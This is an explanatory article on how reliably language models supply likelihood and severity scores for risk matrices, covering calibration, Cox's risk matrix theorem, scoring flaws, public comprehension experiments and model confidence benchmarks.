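# Language models filling in risk matrices: how reliable are the likelihood and severity scores?

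## What a risk matrix is and what a model is asked to supply

A risk matrix is a grid for sorting hazards. One axis shows levels of likelihood and the other shows levels of severity, and the cell where a hazard's two levels meet gives its priority. Risk matrices are common in the military, aviation, drug manufacturing and cybersecurity, and the US Department of Defense put a five-by-four version into its system safety standard in 1984. People usually choose the levels from incident records, experience or group discussion. Some now ask a large language model, a program that is trained on text and writes answers to questions, to choose them instead.

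People fill in risk matrices partly because of legal requirements. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that two mandatory standards in England require both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to carry out risk assessments. Whoever does the assessment has to enter a level in each box, whether or not good data exist.

### One grid, three hazards

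The *Core Information Standard*, from England's National Health Service, includes a safety report with this grid. The letters mark three invented examples of hazards in a hospital's patient record system.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 (A) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 (C) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
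| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 (B) | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Hazard A is a screen that freezes most mornings, so many patients wait longer. Inconvenience to several patients counts as "significant", and the likelihood is very high, so the rating is 4. In hazard B, an allergy warning fails to appear and one patient dies. A single death is "major", and the likelihood is low, which the NHS table defines as "could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not", so the rating is 3. Hazard C is a letter with the wrong appointment time, which causes one patient a wasted journey. The severity is "minor" and the likelihood is medium, so the rating is 2.

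Suppose the hospital colours 1 and 2 green, 3 amber, and 4 and 5 red. The freezing screen then falls in red and the death in amber. The hospital must reduce a risk rated 4, but it can accept one rated 3 if reducing it further is impractical.

The grid alone cannot show whether that order is right, because "low" has no number attached. The usual check is expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 2% yearly chance of losing £500,000 and a 50% yearly chance of losing £20,000 both have an expected loss of £10,000 a year.

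The levels themselves form an ordinal scale: they have an order but no fixed distances. The Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), from Northern Ireland's health service, gives a service interruption of more than 8 hours a severity of 2 and one of more than a week a severity of 4. The second threshold is 21 times the first. The same document nonetheless multiplies severity by likelihood to get a score from 1 to 25, and calls 8 to 12 "high" and 15 upwards "extreme". United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) uses the same products with different bands, so that an 8 is only "moderate" there. (Multiplying also gives the same score to risks of very different size, a fault known as range compression.)

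The source of the likelihood level matters. United Lincolnshire Hospitals define their levels by probability, with one level covering 1% to 10% and the next 10% to 50%. The Business Services Organisation tells staff to use a predicted frequency if they can, a probability over a stated period if they cannot, and verbal descriptions only as a last resort. A frequency normally starts from a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen before anyone considers the particular case. If 12 of the last 400 software updates caused an outage, the base rate is 3%. A model without access to the hospital's log has to get its figure from the prompt and its training text.

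The likelihood score must also refer to the stated harm. Gloucestershire Hospitals illustrate this with falls on a ward. Falls happen daily, so their likelihood is 5, but most do little damage and have a severity of 1 or 2, which gives a score of 5 or 10. A fall that breaks a hip has a severity of 4 but a likelihood of only 1 or 2, which gives a score of 4 or 8. Multiplying the likelihood of any fall by the severity of a broken hip wrongly gives 20. Asking a model "how likely is a fall?" invites this mistake.

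### Where models already fill in the scores

Models now supply such numbers in at least four settings.

- Risk registers are the lists in which organisations keep their known risks, with a score for each. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, collected scores of this sort, asking five models and 50 professionals to rate cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10.
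- Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways a part or process can fail and scores each for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, then multiplies the three. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) covers ChatGPT's attempts at such tables for six consumer products.
- Automotive hazard analysis rates severity, exposure to the situation and controllability, and a lookup table in the standard ISO 26262 turns the ratings into a safety level. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, set nine models this task on industrial cases.
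- Software vulnerability scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which computes a severity from eight components. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had models choose the components from short public descriptions of the flaws.

Some systems also write the rest of the risk assessment. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), a Llama 2 model with access to a document store produced a complete assessment for forestry machinery. The experts who read it worried about overreliance.

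Thinking up hazards and scoring them are separate tasks, and models seem to be better at the first. Wu and colleagues found that models wrote plausible hazard descriptions but classified the risks poorly. So a well-written hazard description is weak evidence that the score beside it is right.

### How to judge a score

Expert scores are also estimates, not measurements. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in particle radiotherapy, describes its inputs as "expert-assigned ordinal quantities". McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, define likelihood as resting on a subjective estimate of probability. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. A model whose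 scores match the experts' estimates may therefore still be wrong about the actual risk.

A probability that a model writes in its answer, such as "about 3%", is called a verbalized probability, and it is the only kind that someone using a chat window sees. Software can also compute a probability from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The two can differ considerably. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on facts about US census respondents, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. Models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident when the researchers read the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, and substantially better calibrated when the prompt asked for a number.

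Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the events given a probability of 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to events that happen than to events that do not. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that did not, and lower is better.

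Take 100 hazards of which 10 go on to happen, and three imaginary assessors.

| Assessor | Probabilities stated | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% for every hazard | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Sorted | 40% for 20 hazards, of which 8 happen; 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 happen | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| Inflated | 90% for the same 20 hazards; 50% for the other 80 | 0.83 | 0.298 |

The flat assessor is perfectly calibrated but useless for setting priorities. As Cruz and colleagues point out, always answering with the base rate is calibrated by definition. The inflated assessor ranks the hazards as well as the sorted one, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% for every hazard. The inflation would not change a ranked list, but it would put far too many hazards in the top rows of a matrix with fixed thresholds.

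Reliability means that the same risk gets the same score when it is rated again, whether in another run, by another rater or with different wording. McGregor and colleagues had five people separately judge 196 possible safeguards for one AI benchmark. All five agreed on 117. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.53, which is considered moderate agreement.

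Validity is how closely a score matches the actual likelihood or severity. An assessor who gives every hazard the same score every day is perfectly reliable, but those scores cannot distinguish one hazard from another. Similarly, a model that returns a 3 all ten times it is given the same prompt is consistent, but the 3 may still be wrong.

### Three different requests

Much confusion about model scores comes from treating three requests as one. A user may ask for the probability of an event ("how likely is an outage of over an hour this year?"), for the model's confidence in its own answer ("how sure are you?"), or for a rating by a written rule ("which level does the table give to a single death?"). An evaluator can check the probability against later events, the confidence against an answer key, and the rating against the rule.

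A model that accurately judges how confident to be in its answers may still estimate event probabilities poorly. In most question-answering tests, each question has one correct answer, so a model that knew everything should be 100% sure every time. But the best possible forecast for an outage, given the information available beforehand, may be 3%. Cruz and colleagues argue that the standard tests therefore cannot show whether a model expresses uncertainty that lies in the outcome itself.

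Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, collected both kinds of number from the same models on the same events. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, stating probabilities for a home win, draw and away win and, separately, an overall confidence from 0 to 1. The averaged match probabilities were roughly calibrated. The confidence figures were useful in another way: from the lowest confidence group to the highest, the share of matches where the favoured outcome occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. But a confidence of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of being right. (Their Brier scores cover three outcomes and run from 0 to 2, so they do not compare directly with the table above.)

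A model's likelihood estimate is easy to confuse with its confidence in that estimate, because one answer may contain both. A prompt in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks for the success rate of attackers at a given step and for the model's confidence in the range it gives. An answer of 0.30 with a confidence of 0.80 means that success is fairly unlikely, but if someone copies 0.80 into the likelihood column by mistake, the matrix will show success as very likely.

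*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that how often an answer occurs in text can also be mistaken for an event probability. A dramatic type of cyberattack, for example, could be widely reported but rare.

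When a rating is calculated by a fixed rule, the calculation is the safer part and doesn't require a language model. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary CVSS calculator reproduced the official base score for all 86,870 vulnerabilities in its dataset. Choosing the inputs is harder. In car safety, for example, the lookup table is fixed, but somebody must still judge whether a driver could control a car that accelerates by itself.

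Filling in a hospital risk matrix requires a model to both forecast and apply rules. Likelihood is a forecast, because the model estimates the probability of an event and assigns it to a level. Scoring severity is mostly a matter of applying a rule when the prompt specifies the harm; one death, for example, is "major". But if the prompt gives only "allergy warning fails to appear", the model must first predict whether the result would be a rash or a death.

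### What it means for a score to add information

A model's score adds information if it helps the user make a better prediction or decision than they could without it. If it only changes how a guess is presented, it makes an unsupported estimate look like an assessment.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the first idea. Let D be the decisions someone already makes, V a new signal, and R(X) the expected payoff from the best possible use of X. The added value of the signal is R(D and V) − R(D).

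Suppose each event among the 100 hazards costs £100,000, and a fix that always works costs £20,000 per hazard. A hospital that knows only the 10% base rate should fix nothing, since the expected loss per hazard is £10,000, and its expected total loss is £1,000,000. With the sorted assessor's scores, it spends £400,000 fixing the 20 hazards at 40% and loses £200,000 to two events among the hazards it left unfixed. The total is £600,000, so using the scores saves £400,000.

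The flat assessor's scores were worth nothing. If a model returns "10%" for every hazard, with a paragraph of reasoning and a coloured cell each time, the hospital still fixes nothing, but it now has a document that looks like a hundred separate assessments. The inflated assessor's ranking contains the same information as the sorted assessor's, so a hospital that had checked past scores against outcomes could recover the full £400,000. A hospital that took the figures at face value would fix all 100 hazards for £2,000,000.

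The value of the scores also depends on what the decision-maker already knows. If the hospital's own engineer had already singled out the same 20 hazards, the sorted scores would add nothing, even though they would be just as accurate. Guo and colleagues note that a low added value can mean either that the signal is uninformative or that the decision-maker has already used its information. Accuracy tests on the model alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

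A model's score can also make a decision worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence when both draw on the same sources, and shows that even an informative signal can then do harm. Suppose the engineer reads the incident log and raises the probability of one hazard from the base rate of 10% to 15%. The engineer then pastes the log into a prompt, and the model also answers 15%. If the engineer counts that answer as independent evidence, the estimate rises to about 22%. The expected loss rises from £15,000 to £22,000, and the hospital buys a fix that costs £20,000 because the engineer counted the same log twice.

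## What the matrix loses even when the inputs are correct

A matrix can rank risks wrongly even if every likelihood and severity is correct, because sorting numbers into a few bands discards much of the information in them. Cox argued in 2008 that matrices have poor resolution, sometimes rate a smaller risk above a larger one, are a bad basis for deciding where to spend money, and use ambiguous categories. Most of these problems don't depend on who supplies the scores, so a better language model won't fix them.

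### One cell, a hundredfold range

A risk matrix can give the same score to risks of very different sizes, a problem called range compression. In a cell for likelihoods of 1% to 10% and losses of $1 million to $10 million, the smallest risk has an expected loss of $10,000 (1% × $1 million) and the largest has an expected loss of $1 million (10% × $10 million). Both have the same colour and score, so someone who sees only the finished matrix can't tell them apart.

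Bands this wide are common. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives examples of fully quantitative bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year and a severity between 1 and 10 deaths (with injuries weighted in). The expected harm in that cell also varies a hundredfold. Bands with no upper limit are worse. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) discusses an oil-drilling matrix whose top severity band is "more than $20 million". A loss of $21 million falls in the same column as the Macondo blowout, which cost BP about $50 billion.

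People who favor risk matrices don't dispute that the format loses information. Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a workshop tool but plots five hypothetical risks that all rate "medium", though their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million. In the same matrix, a risk with an expected loss of $90,000 rates "high".

### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

That last example is a reversal, which is worse than compression because the user gets a wrong answer instead of no answer. Cox showed how bad reversals can get with a grid of only four cells. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk that is high on both is "high", one that is low on both is "low", and the two mixed cells are "medium". Now suppose more severe risks are rarer, so that every risk lies on the line probability = 0.75 − severity.

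| Severity | Probability | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The product is largest in the middle of the line, which falls in the "low" cell. The low risks on the line all have products above 0.125, and the "medium" ones all have products below it. A manager who deals with the medium risks first therefore gets every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong. Cox calls this "worse than useless", since tossing a coin would get half of these comparisons right.

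Cox chose the line to make the matrix fail, but the pattern behind it is common. Organisations work hardest at preventing their worst accidents, so severe events tend to be rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The infections in green cells had risks from 0.003 to 3 on the researchers' scale, a thousandfold range. But the colours put the real infections in the right order. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate hypothetical infections from it. One of these got a yellow rating with a risk of 0.21, while a real virus in a green cell had a risk of 10 by the same curve. I.e. reversal is possible with realistic numbers,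 and it didn't happen with the actual ones. (The severities were powers of ten that the researchers chose by judgement, so this is a fairly loose test.)

A reversal can also happen with ordinary risks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One pipe spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category. The first leak is rated a medium risk because an ounce counts as "negligible" severity, and the second is rated a high risk because 10 pounds counts as "marginal" or "critical". Yet the first pipe loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

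### Why a consistent matrix has few colours

Cox then asked what conditions a matrix must meet to be right at least about the extremes. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the three conditions.

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a risk that grows steadily in both probability and severity can't go from green to red without passing through some other colour.
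- Consistent colouring: cells that contain equally large risks have the same colour, as far as red and green are concerned. Intermediate colours may break this rule.

These determine most of the matrix's design, even though they sound undemanding. Expected loss is likelihood times severity, so a curve through all the points with the same expected loss slopes down from left to right. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts across them. Wherever two cells share an edge, some risks in the lower-rated cell therefore have a higher expected loss than some in the higher-rated cell. This means a red cell can't share an edge with a green one.

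Neither the bottom row nor the left-hand column can contain red. If the likelihood scale starts at zero, the bottom row includes events so unlikely that even a catastrophic one can have a smaller expected loss than an event in the green corner. The same is true of the left-hand column, where severity is close to zero. So a matrix with a green corner and a red corner needs at least one more colour to separate them.

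Together, the three conditions imply that the whole left column and bottom row are green and that the next column and row contain no red. A three-colour 3×3 matrix then has only one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

Adding more colours doesn't help much. Cells that share an edge always overlap in expected loss, so if orange touches yellow, some yellow risks will be larger than some orange ones. Each further reliable distinction needs its own buffer of cells, and small grids have little room for buffers. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, the chance that one of two random risks is red and the other green, so that their colours guarantee the order, is 12% (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) on the 3×3 grid and 22% on the 4×4 grid. In his abstract, Cox gives less than 10% as an example of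 the share of random pairs that a typical matrix can compare correctly and unambiguously.

The NHS grid with the three hazards A, B and C, coloured as before, keeps red and green apart, but the freezing screen (hazard A) is red in the second column from the left, where the theorem allows no red. The theorem's conditions assume that risk means probability times severity and that both scales start at zero, so someone who rejects those assumptions can also reject the colour scheme the theorem requires.

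### Multiplying level numbers

Scores like Northern Ireland's 1 to 25 come from multiplying ordinal levels, and Krisper objects that such products have no definite meaning. In practice, they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose each step up in likelihood means five times the probability and each step up in severity means ten times the loss. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 4 and severity 2 scores 8. Compared with a risk at level 1 on both scales, the first has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times the expected loss, and the second has 5 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 1,250 times. The risk with the lower score therefore has eight times the expected loss of the other.

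This happens because levels on such a scale count multiplications, as logarithms do, and multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms. A fivefold step is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold step. Counting steps above level 1 with those weights puts the risks in the right order, with 4.0 for the first and 3.1 for the second. Even adding the unweighted levels would be an improvement, since the two risks would tie at 6.

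Some schemes do add their ratings. Krisper notes that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 in effect adds its three ratings, which stand for roughly logarithmic scales. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) reproduces a US Army matrix and complains that nobody justifies its weights. Wall describes the scores as weighted products, but each printed number is a sum, 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level. Such weights could be sensible if someone had derived them from the width of the bands.

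### What the two axes leave out

Cox argues that the best use of a budget depends on what each fix costs and how much risk it removes, and the grid shows neither. Suppose a red risk has an expected loss of $1 million and would cost $2 million to eliminate, while a yellow one has an expected loss of $200,000 and needs a $10,000 valve. The colours rank the red risk first, but the valve is a much better purchase. Wall adds that the grid also omits how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. A $10 million loss that one company can easily absorb could bankrupt another.

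The ambiguity objection concerns the inputs, because severity has no single correct level when the consequences are uncertain. A warehouse fire might have a 90% chance of costing £10,000 and a 10% chance of costing £5 million. The typical loss is then £10,000, the worst case is £5 million and the average is £509,000. These could easily belong in three different columns, and a rater could defend any of them.

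Likelihood has similar problems. ISO 26262 gives a driving situation an exposure rating of 2 if it happens a few times a year for most drivers, and 3 if it happens once a month or more for an average driver. Krisper asks where the border is, and whether it might be at six times a year. The standard also lets the analyst measure exposure by how long a situation lasts instead of how often it happens, which can change the rating completely. The rating matters because moving a component down from the strictest safety level to the next can halve the development effort.

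### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

A review by Thomas and colleagues helps show whether these faults are common in practice or occur mostly in critics' examples. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped those from before 2000, kept the 68 that recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30.

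All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight of them, a yellow risk could have a larger expected loss than a red one. In the paper's example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45% chance of losing $1 million is red, with an expected loss of $450,000.

Their main example is a published assessment of a well that may lose drilling fluid. In most of the 30 papers, the worst level gets the highest score, but in five it gets a 1, so the smallest product has top priority. The table shows both ways of scoring. The losses are the midpoints of the bands, except the $50 million for a blowout, which the researchers assumed because that band has no upper limit.

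| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) |

The usual scoring ranks the risks in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses, so the blowout comes last. Numbering the same levels in the other direction puts the blowout first, even though nothing about the well has changed.

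The ranking also depends on where the designer sets the boundaries between bands. Thomas and colleagues redrew the probability bands so that each was a fixed multiple of the one below. When they raised the multiple from 2.15 to 2.25, the fluid losses replaced the well-control problem as the top-ranked risk. That change moves one boundary from 9.9% to 11.4%, and I doubt a designer would have a reason to prefer either value.

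A "lie factor" measures this distortion by dividing the relative change in the real quantity by the relative change in the score. Going from severity 3 to severity 4 in the drilling matrix raises the midpoint loss from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. In all nine papers with enough numbers for an estimate, the average factor was above 1 on at least one axis, and in one paper it reached 5,935 for probability. Any scale that labels tenfold steps 1, 2, 3 will have a high lie factor, which does harm only if readers treat the labels as amounts.

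The evidence that raters avoid extreme levels is mixed. In six papers that each plotted more than 15 outcomes, 83% of probability scores but only 52% of consequence scores were in the middle of the scale. If the middle means levels 2 to 4 on a five-level scale, an even spread would put 60% of scores there. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, also found that likelihood scores in industry data bunched in the centre, and that consequence scores were systematically too high.

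The survey covers only papers from one industry that promoted matrices. It examines the matrices' designs but not what the companies did afterwards. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, though they concede that using one may be better than doing nothing.

### How the public reads a matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments with members of the British public to test whether people read the labels as amounts. They modelled the materials on the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of the most serious risks to the country. The register's likelihood bands ran from under 0.2% to over 25%, each about five times the one below.

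In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two flood risks in one of four formats: an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. The average score was 7.60 with the ordinary matrix and 7.21 with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The logarithmic matrix scored 7.75, which was significantly better than the text but still less than half of the questions. Most people could read the grid, getting nearly 7 of 8 basic questions right, but they had trouble working out what the positions implied.

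The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the axes. Half saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told everyone that each step was a fivefold increase. People averaged 7.61 out of 18 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the larger numbers. The gain remained when the researchers left out questions that asked for ratios such as "five times more likely", so it didn't come only from reading those ratios off the axis. The labels mattered much more than the shape of the cells. People who saw a text with the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key averaged 10.91, slightly more than those who saw an ordinary matrix with the same labels and key.

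The register has adopted the growing cells. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that the 2020 edition used them, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes boxes that get larger along a logarithmic impact scale. But the register still numbers the impacts from 1 to 5, even though changing those labels had a much larger effect than changing the cell sizes. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge a reason for caution, which is that a label like 625 may make a rough assessment look precise.

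Sutherland and Protopopescu found that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. Cutting a likelihood from 11% to 9% may turn a cell from red to yellow, while a larger cut, from 9% to 2%, may not change the colour. The researchers recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform.

Most participants in these studies had no experience with risk matrices and looked at only one or two risks at a time. A safety engineer with fifty risks on a page may do better or worse.

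### What the defence answers

The usual defence is that a matrix is meant for sorting and discussing risks, not for calculation. Talbot's list of benefits includes keeping a workshop on track and prompting discussion, which is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Talbot also points out that Cox asked for caution and careful explanation, not abolition. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that the results should inform a decision but not drive it. Thomas and colleagues would scrap matrices altogether, and say they don't need to offer a replacement, just as a critic of bloodletting didn't need to offer a new treatment.

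I think the defence is right that a matrix can be useful for screening, provided it satisfies weak consistency. Every red risk is then larger than every green one, so the matrix can quickly separate those two groups. Weak consistency doesn't help with the yellow cells or with ranking risks of the same colour.

The argument that a risk matrix is useful because of the discussion it prompts answers the objection about money, as long as people check costs before they spend anything. It doesn't fix the arithmetic. It also assumes that people hold a workshop to discuss the risks, which doesn't happen if a model fills in forty cells in one run and a manager just reads the colours.

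Logarithmic bands limit ranking errors more than critics sometimes allow. Suppose both scales rise in tenfold steps, no band is open-ended, and the score is the sum of the two levels. A risk can then outrank another that is up to ten times larger, but no more, and two risks whose scores differ by 2 or more are always in the right order. But the bands don't improve resolution, because each cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk. Where severe risks tend to be unlikely, many risks will also fall on the same diagonal and get the same score. Vatanpour and colleagues cite Levine, who proposed logarithmic scales but still found that matrices with this pattern were "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

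Better definitions partly answer the ambiguity objection. The survey found one paper in which "frequent" meant more than once a year and another in which it meant more than once in ten years, and putting a number next to the word fixes that. But numerical definitions don't settle whether to rate the warehouse fire by its typical, average or worst loss. The organisation needs a written rule for that, chosen before anyone rates the fire.

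### What happens to a better estimate

Suppose one assessor gives a $5 million loss a probability of 2%, and a second, who has studied the case properly, gives it 8%. The expected loss is $100,000 by the first estimate and $400,000 by the second. A matrix with a band from 1% to 10% puts both estimates in the same cell, so the second assessor's improvement is lost. This happens whether the assessors are engineers or models.

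Near a boundary, however, a small difference in probability can change the score a lot. The three drilling probabilities, 40%, 10% and 5%, sit exactly at the top of their bands. If the chance of a blowout is 6% instead of 5%, its likelihood level rises from 2 to 3 and its score from 12 to 18. It overtakes the well-control problem and turns from yellow to red. Two competent engineers could easily differ by one percentage point, and so could two runs of the same model. So a test that checks only whether a model picked the same colour as an expert can pass a model that was wrong by a factor of five and fail one that was off by one percentage point. Evaluators have to check the probabilities before they go into the grid to find out whether a model's estimates are good.

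## Tests of stated probabilities against known answers and later events

Evaluators can check a model's probabilities against answer keys or later events before those probabilities go into a risk matrix. Forecasts of events are much closer to likelihood scores, but a model's confidence in its answers is easier to test, and some of the errors found that way would also matter in a risk matrix.

### Confidence in quiz answers

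In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. For each question, the models chose an answer and stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was correct. Some questions were spatial puzzles or exact calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers kept the questions private so that no model could train on them, and ran the whole set three times.

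Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

This comparison makes some models look worse than they are, because the guesser improves its Brier score by correctly stating a 25% chance of being right. A fairer comparison is with an assessor who gives the same answers as the model but always states the model's average accuracy as the confidence. That assessor's Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

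| | Correct answers | Brier score with one constant confidence | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence helped a lot in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures, taken at face value, were no more useful than assigning 69% to every answer. Flash-Lite's figures were misleading, because nearly all of them were either close to 25% or above 80% and they had little to do with whether the answer was right. Flash-Lite is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

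On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly gave 25%. This was sensible, but the prompt had defined 25 as guessing among four options. A question like "will this pump fail within a year?" has no such default. Someone who knows nothing about the pump shouldn't say 50% just because there are two possible outcomes.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on easier questions, such as science trivia.

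These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a set in which only the difficulty changes. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. LifeEval resembles likelihood scoring more than an ordinary quiz does, because even the best possible answer is uncertain.

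The models' probabilities averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%. On United Lincolnshire Hospitals' scale, the one-year error would move a hazard from the 1–10% level to the 10–50% level.

Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It can arise without a general bias toward overconfidence. A model that gives about 65% confidence on every question will be overconfident when its chance of being right is 10% and underconfident when it is 90%. Claude Haiku 3 came close to giving the same confidence regardless of difficulty. Its average confidence on LifeEval was 80%, its guesses had a 53% chance of being right, and its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty.

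The five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did much better. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. Their stated and true probabilities correlated at 0.94 across questions, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Michael and colleagues note that the life tables may have been in the training data. A model is less likely to have seen failure rates for a particular hospital's software.

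The researchers also found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from the reasoning models. Rounding 62% to 60% does no harm, but a model that uses only multiples of 5% cannot give a probability between 0% and 5%, where many serious hazards belong.

### The signal inside the model

A model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may still have the relevant information. Researchers can use its activations, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, to predict whether its answer will be right more accurately than its stated confidence does.

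Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations predict how often it answers a question correctly. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model only for an answer, without mentioning confidence, and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They ran each question 50 times to measure the model's success rate, and fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to predict that rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate when questions were grouped by success rate.

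They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model states when asked. The weights of the two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

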